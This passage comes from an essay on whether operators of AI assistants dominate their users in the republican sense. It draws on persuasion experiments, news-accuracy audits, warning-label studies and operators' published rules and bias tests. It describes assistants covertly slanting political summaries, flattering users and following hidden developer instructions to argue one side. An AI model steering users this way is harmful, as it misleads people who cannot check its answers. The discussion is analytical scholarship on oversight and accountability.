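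The slant can also affect decisions about public money. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), people discussed political topics and divided a budget among four areas of government with the help of a liberal, conservative or neutral model. The neutral model refused to take a position on 76% of the questions in a standard political test, the conservative one on 6% and the liberal one on none. The paper concludes that biased models can influence such decisions. Adjusting for participants' demographic characteristics made no significant difference.

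### Whether warnings help

If a short warning cancelled these effects, the capacity to interfere would be easy to disarm. The results so far conflict.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a model instructed to change their views. Participants who first read that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively changed their opinions 48% less, a difference of only about two points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which way the model would argue didn't add any significant protection. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that warning participants that the model leaned towards the party they opposed also made it less persuasive.

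Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias beforehand and told others afterwards, but neither group's views shifted any less than those of people who weren't told. In Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people discussed real conflicts in their personal lives with a flattering assistant. A label saying that it might validate them even when they were wrong made them trust it less, but didn't reliably reduce its effect on how right they thought they were. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that labelling a policy message as AI-generated didn't significantly change its persuasiveness, even though nearly everyone believed the label.

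One explanation for these results is that warnings help people resist an opponent. Orchinik and Rand's models produced arguments against the participant's view, except where that view was near the middle, so a warned participant had an opposing argument to resist. A flattered user has no opponent, and neither does a writer whose own essay contains the slant. A label reading only "AI" gives no reason to suspect a motive. If this explanation is right, warnings will be least useful in cases like the voter's, where the assistant appears to be on her side. Nobody has tested it directly.

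In Orchinik and Rand's study, about half of the persuasion disappeared when people learned that the model might have an agenda. That half may have depended on their ignorance, but the warning may also have led them to dismiss good arguments, so the drop is not a clear measure of interference. The researchers say that future work should look for ways to make people more discerning, rather than more sceptical of everything.

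### From the laboratory to the polling station

Most participants in these experiments were paid to pay attention. Conversations in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues lasted a median of 14 minutes, which the researchers admit is hard to reproduce elsewhere. Participants in Lin's experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). The researchers asked people about their opinions and preferences but didn't observe how they voted. There is good reason to expect smaller effects in a real campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues cite 59 randomised experiments in which political advertisements had small effects regardless of the message, sender or receiver. They also note that how many people encounter a message tends to matter more than how persuasive it is.

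Some of these limits matter less for an assistant than for a campaign. A campaign has to compete for a voter's attention, but a voter who asks an assistant a question already wants to read the answer. She may not spend 14 minutes on it, but in the 2025 experiments, a single 200-word message had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a full conversation with the same model. The fading of the effect also matters less if she votes the next morning. But a summary with a slight tilt is likely to move her less than a message written to persuade, and journalists and rivals can more easily spot a heavier tilt. Nobody yet knows whether small influences add up over years of daily use.

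The evidence gives decent support to the claim that an operator could noticeably shift what many users think about an unfamiliar public question, but not to the stronger claim that AI assistants are swinging elections.

### How large the capacity must be

The weaker claim is enough because premise 2 requires only that the operator be *able* to interfere, even if it never does. The experiments are good evidence of that ability because the researchers acted much as an operator could. They took ordinary models and made them favor one side, often using only written instructions. If the effects vanished completely outside the laboratory, premise 2 would fail because the operator would be unable to interfere.

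But some abilities to interfere are too slight or too remote to count. If any conceivable power to interfere were enough for domination, everyone would dominate everyone, and there would be no point in complaining about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of "cheap domination." The political scientist Keith Dowding raised the same worry about groups, since for anything a person might do, some coalition of other people could always stop them.

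Republicans reply that an ability has to be realistic. A classroom of students could chase out their professor if they all acted together, but no student has reason to expect the others to join in, so the professor can ignore the possibility. An operator doesn't face this obstacle, because its staff already work together.

How large a shift in opinion must be is harder to settle, and no republican theorist has proposed a number of points. A sensible threshold is that the operator could change what someone concludes about a question that is still open for her. By that standard, the same operator has much more power over some people than others. A shift of ten points could change the vote of someone who starts at 45 out of 100 but would hardly matter to someone who starts at 5. The operator has most power over people like the voter, who had one evening and no firm opinion, and much less over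 a committed partisan in a presidential race.

Premise 2 therefore holds in her case, mainly because of misrepresentation. Skilled humans also moved opinions in the experiments, so the premise would be true of a gifted canvasser as well as the operator.

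## When reliance becomes dependence, and how it differs from trusting newspapers and experts

A gifted canvasser might change the voter's mind as effectively as an assistant could, but the voter can close the door on him and ask a neighbour whether his story is true. According to premise 3, she is in a weaker position with the assistant because she depends on it and cannot check it. It is much easier to show that she cannot check the assistant than that she depends on it.

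### When stopping costs too much

Someone who buys bread at the nearest bakery relies on it, but if there is another bakery a street away, the baker has no hold over her. Reliance becomes dependence when a person can't stop relying on something, or replace it with something as good, without serious loss. Lovett's exit costs measure that loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Pansardi with the suggestion that exit costs and power may not be separate conditions. An employer's power over a worker, for example, may just be control over something the worker can't get any other way.

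Maas reaches a similar view through the work of Cristiano Castelfranchi, who studies how power arises from need. On Castelfranchi's account, a person depends on someone else when she lacks the skill, resource or opportunity to reach a goal alone and the other party can supply it. The other party can then let her reach the goal or not, which is already a form of power over her. Maas's example is a loan applicant whose bank scores applications with an algorithm. The applicant can't approve her own loan, so she depends on the bank and on the people who built the algorithm. Her dependence is greater if there is only one bank, and it matters more if she needs the money for a house than if she wants spare cash.

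The voter's goal is to vote responsibly tomorrow. She lacks the time to read the lease and perhaps the training to understand it, and the assistant makes up for both. By Castelfranchi's definition alone, the operator therefore has power over her, but so does a baker over his customers, so the definition has to be narrowed by how much the dependent person would lose by leaving. The voter would lose far less than someone who loses a job. Switching to a rival assistant would take a few minutes, and she would lose whatever the old one had stored about her circumstances. Giving up assistants altogether would take an evening with the council's papers, and she might understand less than she would have with an assistant.

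But how easily people can leave is a less reliable guide to the operator's power than to the bank's. An applicant knows when the bank has refused her a loan. The operator's main power is to misrepresent, and being able to leave easily only protects people who know when to leave. A worker who finds her pay docked can start looking for another job that afternoon, but if the voter's summary leaves out the strongest argument against the lease, nothing prompts her to look elsewhere. Easy switching would nearly settle the question for the worker, but the answer for the voter depends heavily on what she can check.

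### What a user could check

She might want to check the answer in front of her, the assistant's general tendency, or what the assistant tells other people.

Checking a single answer is sometimes easy. If an assistant wrongly says that a lease runs for fifteen years, the user can find the mistake in five minutes by opening the contract. Checking that nothing important is missing is much harder, because the user would need to know the arguments already or do the reading they were trying to avoid. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get the facts right while failing on context and judgement, and can subtly legitimise conspiracy theories in the process. Someone who verified every fact in such an answer could still be misled.

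The general tendency is a statistical matter. Suppose the voter wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 20 of the assistant's answers are slanted. If exactly 1 in 20 were slanted, a randomly chosen answer would have a 0.95 chance of being fair, and *n* such answers would all be fair with a probability of 0.95ⁿ. She needs *n* to be large enough that an unbroken run of fair answers would be surprising:

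0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ log 0.05 ÷ log 0.95 ≈ 58.4

She therefore has to check 59 answers and find no slant in any. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence, she has to check about 3,000. At ten minutes per answer, the first check takes nearly ten hours and the second about 500.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that she recognises every slant she sees, and most people in the autocomplete experiments did not. It also assumes that she picks answers at random from everything the assistant writes. An operator that wanted to influence the water vote would slant only answers about the water lease, which might be one in a million. She would do better to ask 59 differently worded questions about the lease, but checking the answers would teach her so much about it that she would no longer need the assistant.

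The result also applies only to the settings under which she collected the answers, so she can't use it to judge the next update. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found such a change in its 2025 audit of how chatbots handle false claims. The chatbots had declined to answer some of the prompts a year earlier, but in 2025 they answered all of them and got 35% wrong. Someone who trusted an assistant because it declined to answer when it lacked reliable information would have been relying on something it no longer did.

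Answers can vary over much shorter periods. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers at the British charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. But in a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

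What the assistant tells other people is hardest for her to check, because she can't see their screens. Suppose the operator had the assistant stress lower taxes to residents who worry about money and new pipes to residents who worry about their health. Every answer could be true, but each resident would get a case for the lease that nobody else had a chance to dispute. She and her neighbours could compare their answers, but these might differ without anyone having intended it. The EBU and BBC list undue sensitivity to the wording of a question, including a tendency to flatter the questioner, among the common failures of assistants.

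### How much people rely on assistants for news

Few people currently depend on assistants for their news. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people surveyed worldwide use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% call AI their main source. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest.

The people most likely to use chatbots for news also tend to have the most alternatives. Among the most avid news consumers, 18% use them, compared with 7% of people who get news just once a day. By Lovett's standard, the avid consumers aren't dependent, since they could stop using chatbots and still have their newspapers and broadcasters.

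These figures probably understate how many people rely on AI as the voter does. A question about a local ballot measure may not feel like "news" to the person asking it, and people use assistants for general information much more than for news. When the consumer group Which? surveyed 4,189 British adults in September 2025, more than half said they used AI to search the web. About half of those users trusted the answers to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, as did two-thirds of frequent users.

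People also use assistants to judge other sources. In the Reuters Institute survey, 33% of those who use chatbots for news ask them whether a news source is reliable. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is low. Looking for outside help makes sense there, but someone who relies on an assistant to tell her which newspapers to believe can't easily use those newspapers to check the assistant. She would also lose more by giving up the assistant than a reader with a free press to fall back on.

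Many assistants cite their sources, which would make checking easier if people opened them. Across 27 countries and territories, 4% of all respondents told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. Most of this gap exists because only 9% of people there use chatbots for news. The figures imply that roughly four in ten of those who do always or often click through. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Both figures are self-reported, and people may overstate how often they click.

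Chatbot users who do click on a link are more likely than search users to say they want to verify the story or learn about its source. This is encouraging, but it suggests that people check when something already seems doubtful, so a well-written but slanted answer would not prompt them to check.

### How often the answers are wrong

The largest study of accuracy is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU and BBC report that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems, such as attributing a false claim to a broadcaster that never made it, were the most common, at 31%. A fifth of the answers had major accuracy problems.

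According to the industry conference Radiodays Europe, 76% of Gemini's answers and 30% of Perplexity's had significant problems. The assistants refused to answer less than 1% of the time. When testers from Radio France asked in May 2025 who the Pope was, one assistant answered that it was Francis, who had died weeks before.

Assistants' answers about the news show signs of improvement. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, points out that 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems in the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, and 37% in the later one. OpenAI and Google have replaced their models several times since then. But Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości*, reports that a Polish replication presented in January 2026 gave similar results to the international study. The graders also had an interest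 in the outcome, because they work for broadcasters that compete with assistants for an audience, and the EBU (2025) was pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on media and digital services.

A more recent study, published by the start-up Forum AI in May 2026, assessed answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so its figures deserve more caution than the journalists' grades. It also found that the answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried errors. If this is right, a user who judges answers by how well researched they look may do worse than one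 who picks at random.

Errors of this kind make interference harder to detect, though they aren't interference themselves. A deliberate error would be easier to notice in a newspaper that almost never made mistakes. If the 45% rate applied to the voter's questions, she would have a 5% chance of getting five answers in a row without a significant problem, and would almost certainly never get 59 in a row. She would find faults almost at once and would then have to work out whether they favoured one side. If 60% of the faults favoured the lease, she would need about 200 faulty answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual level of statistical significance.

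Some users also face a language barrier when they check a chatbot's answers. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes an audit that tested six chatbots on news from six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English. Yet nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English. A Hindi speaker who wants to check an answer about her own region may therefore have to rely on English sources, which she may not be able to read.

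### Whether relying on an assistant makes it harder to stop

It can become harder over time for a person to stop relying on an AI intermediary if she loses the ability to manage alone. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that this is likely because the answers are reliable. Hila distinguishes between believing something because one understands the reasons for it and believing it because a dependable source said so. Language models support the second kind of belief. As they become more dependable, people have less incentive to work through the reasons and eventually become less able to do their part as professionals and citizens. If Hila is right, fixing the errors that the broadcasters found would make users better informed and also more dependent.

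The experimental evidence for this argument is thin. The best-known controlled study, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025), involved nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% better during practice than pupils without one, but 17% worse in a later exam that they all sat unaided. A version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers largely avoided this harm.

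Pupils who want to finish their mathematics homework differ greatly from adults who want to vote on ballot measures. The finding that carries over best is that the loss of skill depended on how the chatbot worked, which the operator decides. An operator can design an assistant that teaches people to read a contract or one that makes reading it unnecessary, so it has some influence over how hard it will be for its users to leave.

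A different risk is that people stop using the skill they still have. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports a warning from the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, that people tend to follow incorrect advice from automated systems, overlooking signs of error or assuming that the system's judgement is better than their own. A voter who could spot a mistake in the lease summary may not look for one.

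### Do doctors and persuaders dominate too?

If needing someone's help and being unable to check it were enough for domination, far more than AI would count as dominating. Marilyn Friedman raised this problem for republicanism in 2008, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the most common sort of objection to the theory. Naturally persuasive people could talk the gullible out of their savings, even if they never do, and a carer could infect a wound instead of cleaning it. Friedman thought it absurd to call all these people dominators, and worse to have the state hinder persuasiveness. This is the problem of cheap domination again, but here the ability to do harm is realistic, so the reply that worked for the professor's students doesn't help.

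Friedman's own remedy was to count only actual or attempted interference as domination. This excludes the honest carer, but it also excludes the kindly slaveholder, whose power republicans set out to condemn. The philosopher Christopher McCammon instead reserves domination for power that can impose one person's will on another, typically by making refusal worse for that person than compliance. An operator that can shift average opinion by several points can't count on moving any particular voter, so by this test it would not dominate. But the test suits bosses and tyrants better than deceivers. Most deceivers would not count as dominating either, because someone who doesn't know she is being misled will go along without the threat of a penalty.

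Philosophers who study expertise have shown that part of the problem is unavoidable. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig argued that it can be rational to believe an expert even without having the evidence or being able to follow it. He pointed to a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could vouch for all of it. Someone who insisted on checking everything would have cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who trusted the right people. Being unable to check a source is therefore not enough to justify a complaint, and the voter may be quite reasonable to trust her assistant.

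Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five things a novice can consider when two experts disagree: how well each one argues, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified judges say about them, what interests and biases they have, and how often they have been right before. Most people use some version of this list when they choose a surgeon, but it gives a voter less help in deciding whether to trust an AI assistant.

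She can't learn much from how well the assistant argues, since models argue fluently for whichever side their instructions favour. Agreement among several assistants is useful evidence only if they reached their answers independently, and models trained on similar text in similar ways may not have. Goldman made the same point about followers who repeat whatever their guru says. Perhaps nobody outside the company knows whether it has an interest in water privatisation. The assistant's track record is hard to judge because of the problems with sampling and updates already described. Qualified judges are the most promising source of evidence, because broadcasters and fact checkers have begun to test assistants as examiners test surgeons. But they test a few dozen or a few thousand questions, and hers is unlikely to be among them.

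### What makes a doctor safer to trust

Patients depend on their doctors more deeply than the voter depends on her assistant. A patient may die without treatment, can't repeat the diagnosis herself, and gets advice that nobody else hears. If doctors still don't dominate their patients, the explanation must be something other than a lack of dependence.

| | Can the user turn to a rival? | Can others see what the user saw? | Who answers for misleading advice? | Does it adapt to the user in private? |
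|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Usually, though often not for local news | Yes, every reader gets the same page | An editor, and the courts in cases of libel | Hardly at all in print |
| Search engine | Yes | In part: rankings vary, but the linked pages are public | Mainly the publishers of the linked pages | Somewhat |
| Doctor | Usually, through a second opinion | Only colleagues who read the notes | The doctor, who can lose a lawsuit or a licence | Yes |
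| Assistant | Yes, within minutes | No, unless the user shares the conversation | The operator, which has no professional licence to lose | Yes |

A doctor speaks to each patient in private, but professional discipline makes up for the lack of witnesses. Doctors must keep notes that another doctor can follow, and a patient who learns that she was deceived can complain to people who can end the doctor's career. Newspapers need no licence and may slant the news freely, but they do it in public. If the local paper leaves out the case against the lease, the opponents can see the omission and write to the editor or print a leaflet. The voter benefits from their vigilance even if she never notices the slant.

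Search engines are the closest comparison to AI assistants, but the two differ in their use of links. Ozturkcan (2026) argues in *Zero-click AI epistemic injustice and the governance of digital knowledge infrastructures* that hyperlinks have served as a distributed form of accountability, because they let readers trace a claim to an identifiable source. A system removes that accountability when it composes its own answer and displays it without prominent sources or a need to visit another page. Ozturkcan doesn't think the harm is inevitable. An assistant that displays its sources clearly is more like a search engine, at least for users who open them, but those links support only what the assistant included, so users still have to search for what it left out.

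An AI assistant advises people in private, as a doctor does, but like a newspaper it is not subject to professional discipline. Competition offers its users some protection, since they can easily switch to another assistant. But competition protects people best when they can tell good service from bad, as bakery customers can.

This comparison also answers much of Friedman's objection. If patients in an isolated hospital can't leave, question or sue their doctor, and nobody else reads his notes, it isn't absurd to say that he dominates them, however well he treats them. Ordinary doctors are different because law and custom make abuse risky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar reply about carers, that domination depends on whether someone can interfere without risking a sanction, not on whether interference is physically possible. On this view, doctors show how a society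 can make deep dependence safe, so they are poor evidence that dependence never amounts to domination.

Gädeke thinks that whether carers dominate the people in their charge depends on the background structure of permission, standing and accountability, and not just on the sum of risks and penalties. Suppose a man who has just escaped from slavery robs an elderly slaveholder on the road. The robber briefly has uncontrolled power over his victim, but it would be strange to say that he dominates the slaveholder, who has law and custom on his side. Similarly, a persuasive swindler who empties someone's bank account commits a crime, but his skill doesn't give him a higher standing than his victim, whom the courts will still hear.

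This reply partly supports the charge that operators dominate users and partly weakens it. The operator's power is robust, unlike a mugger's, and the voter has no recognised standing to ask why her summary took the form it did, whereas a patient can demand an explanation from her doctor. But users aren't a group of inferior status, and they include the operator's own staff. If domination is fundamentally about status, the voter's claim to be dominated is much weaker than the slave's or the wife's, and weaker than it seems under Pettit's definition.

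### How far the voter depends on her assistant

The voter can check the length of the lease, but she can't tell whether the summary was slanted or what the assistant told anyone else. This part of premise 3 is true of her and of nearly everyone who asks about an unfamiliar subject. The claim that she *depends* on the assistant is weaker. She could use rival assistants or read the public documents, and she relies on this assistant mostly because she has only one evening.

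She would depend on the assistant more if the local newspaper had closed, if she couldn't read the language of the contract, or if ten years of asking assistants had left her unable to follow a council report. Some people are already in one of these positions, and the reply that they could look it up themselves is weak in their case.

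## What would count as control over the assistant, and how much of it exists

Patients can trust their doctors partly because they can complain to people who can end a doctor's career. Premise 4 is that users have no such control over an operator's power. Whether this is true depends on what counts as control, and republicans have proposed three standards.

### Three standards of control

Pettit's early view was that power is arbitrary unless something forces it to track the interests of the people subject to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he meant the interests that people avow, or would readily avow if asked, rather than what is objectively good for them. By this standard, the operator's power over the voter would not be arbitrary if something forced the operator to give users what they say they want, such as a fair account of both sides. It would still be arbitrary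 if the operator did this only because it happened to want to.

This standard has a serious weakness when applied to assistants. The interests people avow depend on what they have heard, so we can't use a theory based on those interests to detect the domination of people whom propaganda has thoroughly shaped. An operator could meet the standard by changing what its users want. In 1997 Pettit wrote that we can find out which power is arbitrary only through public discussion "in which people may speak for themselves". But if people prepare for that discussion by asking an assistant, the operator may influence how they judge its power.

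Pettit's later standard requires people to direct the power they live under, and to be able to contest its use, on equal terms. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he asks whether those who lose a political decision could put it down to tough luck rather than to the will of someone with power over them. For an assistant, this would mean that users or their representatives helped to set its instructions and could challenge any instruction by appealing to someone able to change it. A large corporate customer's complaint would count for no more than an individual voter's.

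Critics reply that hardly any citizen has meaningful control over a modern state, so by this standard every democracy may dominate its citizens. Republicans could require only a *fair* share of control, but Pettit wanted to define domination without relying on moral ideas such as fairness.

Lovett's standard is the least demanding. In his earlier work, power stops being arbitrary once effective rules, procedures or goals reliably constrain it and everyone concerned knows what they are. The people subject to the power need not have written the rules. Lovett thinks democracy may be the best way to reduce domination, but he also thinks this doesn't follow from the definition and needs a separate argument.

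### A ruling group that writes down its privileges

Lovett uses an imaginary society to defend his view. One group has far more power than the others and uses it directly, without constraint and for its own benefit. The other groups are too weak to challenge its position, so they ask only that it write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them impartially. The ruling group agrees, because the rules will favour it anyway.

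For Lovett, this reform reduces domination. Very little has changed by either of Pettit's standards, because the rules don't track the weaker groups' interests and those groups have no share in making them. Lovett accepted the uncomfortable implication that apartheid in South Africa might have ceased to be domination if its officials had strictly followed explicit rules, though he could still call it oppressive.

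McCammon's work helps explain what is right about Lovett's view. Suppose a reliably enforced rule allows a powerful man to put his neighbour in the stocks but not to whip him. The neighbour is still badly off, but the powerful man no longer decides alone what happens to the neighbour. But a group can also decide alone, which is a problem for Lovett's view. Under apartheid, individual white officials had to follow laws, but the black majority had no say in making them.

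An operator that publishes rules for its assistant resembles Lovett's ruling group in some ways, since it writes the rules itself to suit its own purposes. But the weaker groups in his story also got independent judges, so rules that only the operator interprets and enforces would fail even Lovett's standard.

### Do contested values need a democratic justification?

Some writers think only a democratic process could make an operator's choices legitimate. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) examine the case for this in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*. Alignment here means getting an AI system to act within chosen constraints. They quote Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling's warning that aligning AI with a given moral scheme "may lead to unjust value imposition or even domination".

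Reasonable people disagree about values, and about whether there are correct values at all. On this argument, an operator therefore can't justify its constraints by proving them right. Advocates of democratic control hope to justify the constraints politically instead, by giving everyone affected a say in them.

Part of the case is about results. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. If 101 voters each have an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters seldom judge independently and that a panel of experts could use the same theorem. They add that the theorem assumes there is a right answer, which the democrats' own argument puts in doubt.

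The other part of the case is about coercion, whatever the results. Imagine a personal assistant that won't buy meat because its constraints forbid it. If this coerces the user, the coercer is whoever set the constraints, much as an abusive partner can coerce someone by limiting what they can do with their bank account. Steingrüber and Baum think that democrats must establish four claims:

1. An AI's constraints can coerce its users.
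2. This coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic process could justify it.
4. Leaving the constraints to experts could not prevent the problem.

They raise doubts about all four. Someone who can easily buy the meat herself or use a different AI isn't coerced, just as a vegan supermarket's customers aren't. Operators or experts could therefore prevent coercion without a vote by making sure that several differently aligned systems are available. Deep uncertainty about values is also in tension with confidence that coercion is wrong, although people may be surer of some values than of others.

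Experts might also have their own justification. One rule for acting under moral uncertainty, "maximise expected choiceworthiness", weights each moral view by how likely it is to be correct. Suppose an assistant's designers are 70% confident in a view that gives 10 points to keeping quiet about a user's political mistake and none to speaking up, and 30% confident in a view that gives 30 points to speaking up and none to keeping quiet. Keeping quiet scores 0.7 × 10 = 7 and speaking up scores 0.3 × 30 = 9, so under this rule the assistant should speak up, even though the designers think this is probably wrong.

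One doubt about the third claim is that any democratic process needs rules, such as one person one vote, that some people could reasonably reject, and using the process to justify its own rules would be circular. Another is that a process that counts only what everyone accepts may produce too few constraints to regulate an AI. Someone would then have to add more, which brings back the original problem.

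Some of these doubts apply to the charge of domination better than others. The designers' calculation might show that they had good reasons, but on Pettit's view, power used for good reasons can still be uncontrolled, and here the designers choose all the numbers. The supermarket reply works for a refusal but much less well for a slant that the user doesn't notice. The worry about circularity is a serious problem for Pettit's later standard, because someone has to decide what "equal terms" means before anyone can contest anything on those terms.

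Steingrüber and Baum end up favouring a mixture, at least for some uses, of expert judgement, public input and safeguards against monopoly.

### What users can adjust for themselves

Some means of control already exist, but they differ in who can use them, whether they apply to a slanted answer about something like the water lease, and whether the operator can take them away.

| Arrangement | Who can invoke it? | Does it cover slanted answers on public questions? | Can the operator revoke it? |
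|---|---|---|---|
| User settings | Any user | Only a slant the user thinks to guard against | Yes |
| Leaving the service | Any user | Only a slant the user notices or suspects | No, but it can make leaving harder |
| Operators' published rules | Anyone can complain, but only the operator decides | Yes | Yes |
| Operators' bias tests | The operator, and outsiders where the test is public | Yes, on average over many topics | Yes, though not tests already published |
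| EU AI Act | Regulators, to whom users can complain | Only serious manipulation | No |
| State audit laws | The state and the auditors | Only if the audit includes them | No |
| White House accord | Nobody can enforce it in court | Not directly | Yes |

Settings give the voter real but limited control. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes options for adjusting ChatGPT's tone and giving it standing instructions, and says these controls "don't change the facts". She could tell her assistant to always begin with the best argument against a proposal. This would protect her from some slants, but she would still be relying on the operator's system to follow her instruction.

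Her instructions also rank below other people's. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, sets out a chain of command. "Root" rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's system-level instructions come next, followed by those of developers (businesses that build products on the model), those of users, and finally guidelines that context can override without an explicit instruction. Objectivity is a user-level default, so a developer can switch it off.

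OpenAI gives the example of a developer who instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. If a user then asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model should say no and argue against it. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. It forbids some kinds of intentional deception, and in ChatGPT itself it doesn't let outside customisation introduce biases that could undermine informed opinion. But a voter using a chatbot on another website might be subject to the power of that site's owner as well as OpenAI's.

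OpenAI relies partly on competition to restrain developers, expecting those who impose overly restrictive rules on users to do worse in an open market. Competition does little about hidden slants, and even a user who leaves because of one only escapes the operator's power without gaining any control over it. If enough users leave, the operator may change course, but this isn't control on equal terms, because a business with thousands of accounts has far more influence than an individual voter.

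### Rules that operators write for themselves

Operators' own rules address slanted answers more directly than any of the laws discussed below. Under the Model Spec, an assistant must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and OpenAI counts selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as steering. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) also highlights the company's promise never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages in ChatGPT. If OpenAI keeps this promise, its staff will not add a sentence favouring the water lease to the system prompt.

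How firm the promise is depends on how it can be changed. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final version. Outsiders can send comments, and OpenAI says that public feedback has led to many changes, but outsiders have no vote and nobody has to answer their objections. OpenAI revised the document again in August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe the main revisions and mention "a few other small changes".

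Anthropic sets out its rules for Claude in *Claude's constitution*, which it uses in training and calls "the final authority on our vision for Claude". Anthropic writes in it that the document is likely to change in important ways, although the name suggests a text that binds the company. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* proposes that before amending the document, Anthropic always consult Amanda Askell, who works on it, and the latest Claude Opus model, and say publicly if it overrides either of them. This modest restraint would make it harder to change the rules quietly, but it wouldn't give users any say.

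Anthropic also addresses the constitution mainly to the model rather than to users, whereas OpenAI writes the Model Spec primarily for people. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany objects that the constitution seems to underplay the effects on individuals and on humanity. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, found it unclear what the constitution means for the average user.

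Published rules make a difference, even without a judge. OpenAI argues that they constrain change because the company has to make any change explicit, and anyone can indeed compare two versions of a public document. A company that secretly broke its promise would also risk legal action, since American regulators can act against deceptive business practices. But it could avoid that risk by openly withdrawing the promise first.

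Outsiders also can't easily tell when an operator has broken a rule. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can teach behaviour that nobody intended. Anthropic makes a similar admission and promises to report such departures. A slanted answer therefore doesn't prove that anyone broke a promise. The Model Spec also allows the assistant to refuse to reveal confidential instructions, although it normally shouldn't lie about them.

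### How operators test their own assistants for bias

In October 2025, OpenAI published a test of political bias based on about 500 questions. It covered 100 topics, with five versions of each question, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative in wording. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes how another model, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers for five faults:

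- dismissing the user's view;
- amplifying the user's political slant;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more fully than the other;
- refusing to discuss politics without good reason.

On a bias scale from 0 (none) to 1, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored at worst 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models showed little bias on neutral questions, more on emotionally charged ones, and the most on those with strongly liberal wording.

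OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That total includes recipes and computer code, so the rate among political responses could be higher. If one response in a hundred were about politics, it could be as high as 1%. The test also left out web search, which an assistant may well use to answer a question about a local lease.

A month later, Anthropic published a test that anyone can download and run. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how the company gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair came from opposite political sides, and a model did well if it helped both equally. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers.

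| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic deserves credit for reporting that two competitors scored slightly higher than its own models. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the answers for even-handedness, its grades matched Claude's 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. But this doesn't prove that either model's grades are right, since both might make the same mistakes. Anthropic also tested some models with their system prompts and others without, and found that these prompts can noticeably affect the results. The test covered mostly American politics and looked at only one answer at a time.

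Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company was also working with three outside organisations on a broader review of how its models handle free expression, including political conversations. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated that October, repeated the company's commitment to neutrality but gave no new bias scores. OpenAI also said it would not run political advertisements "this cycle", which leaves it free to decide differently before the next election.

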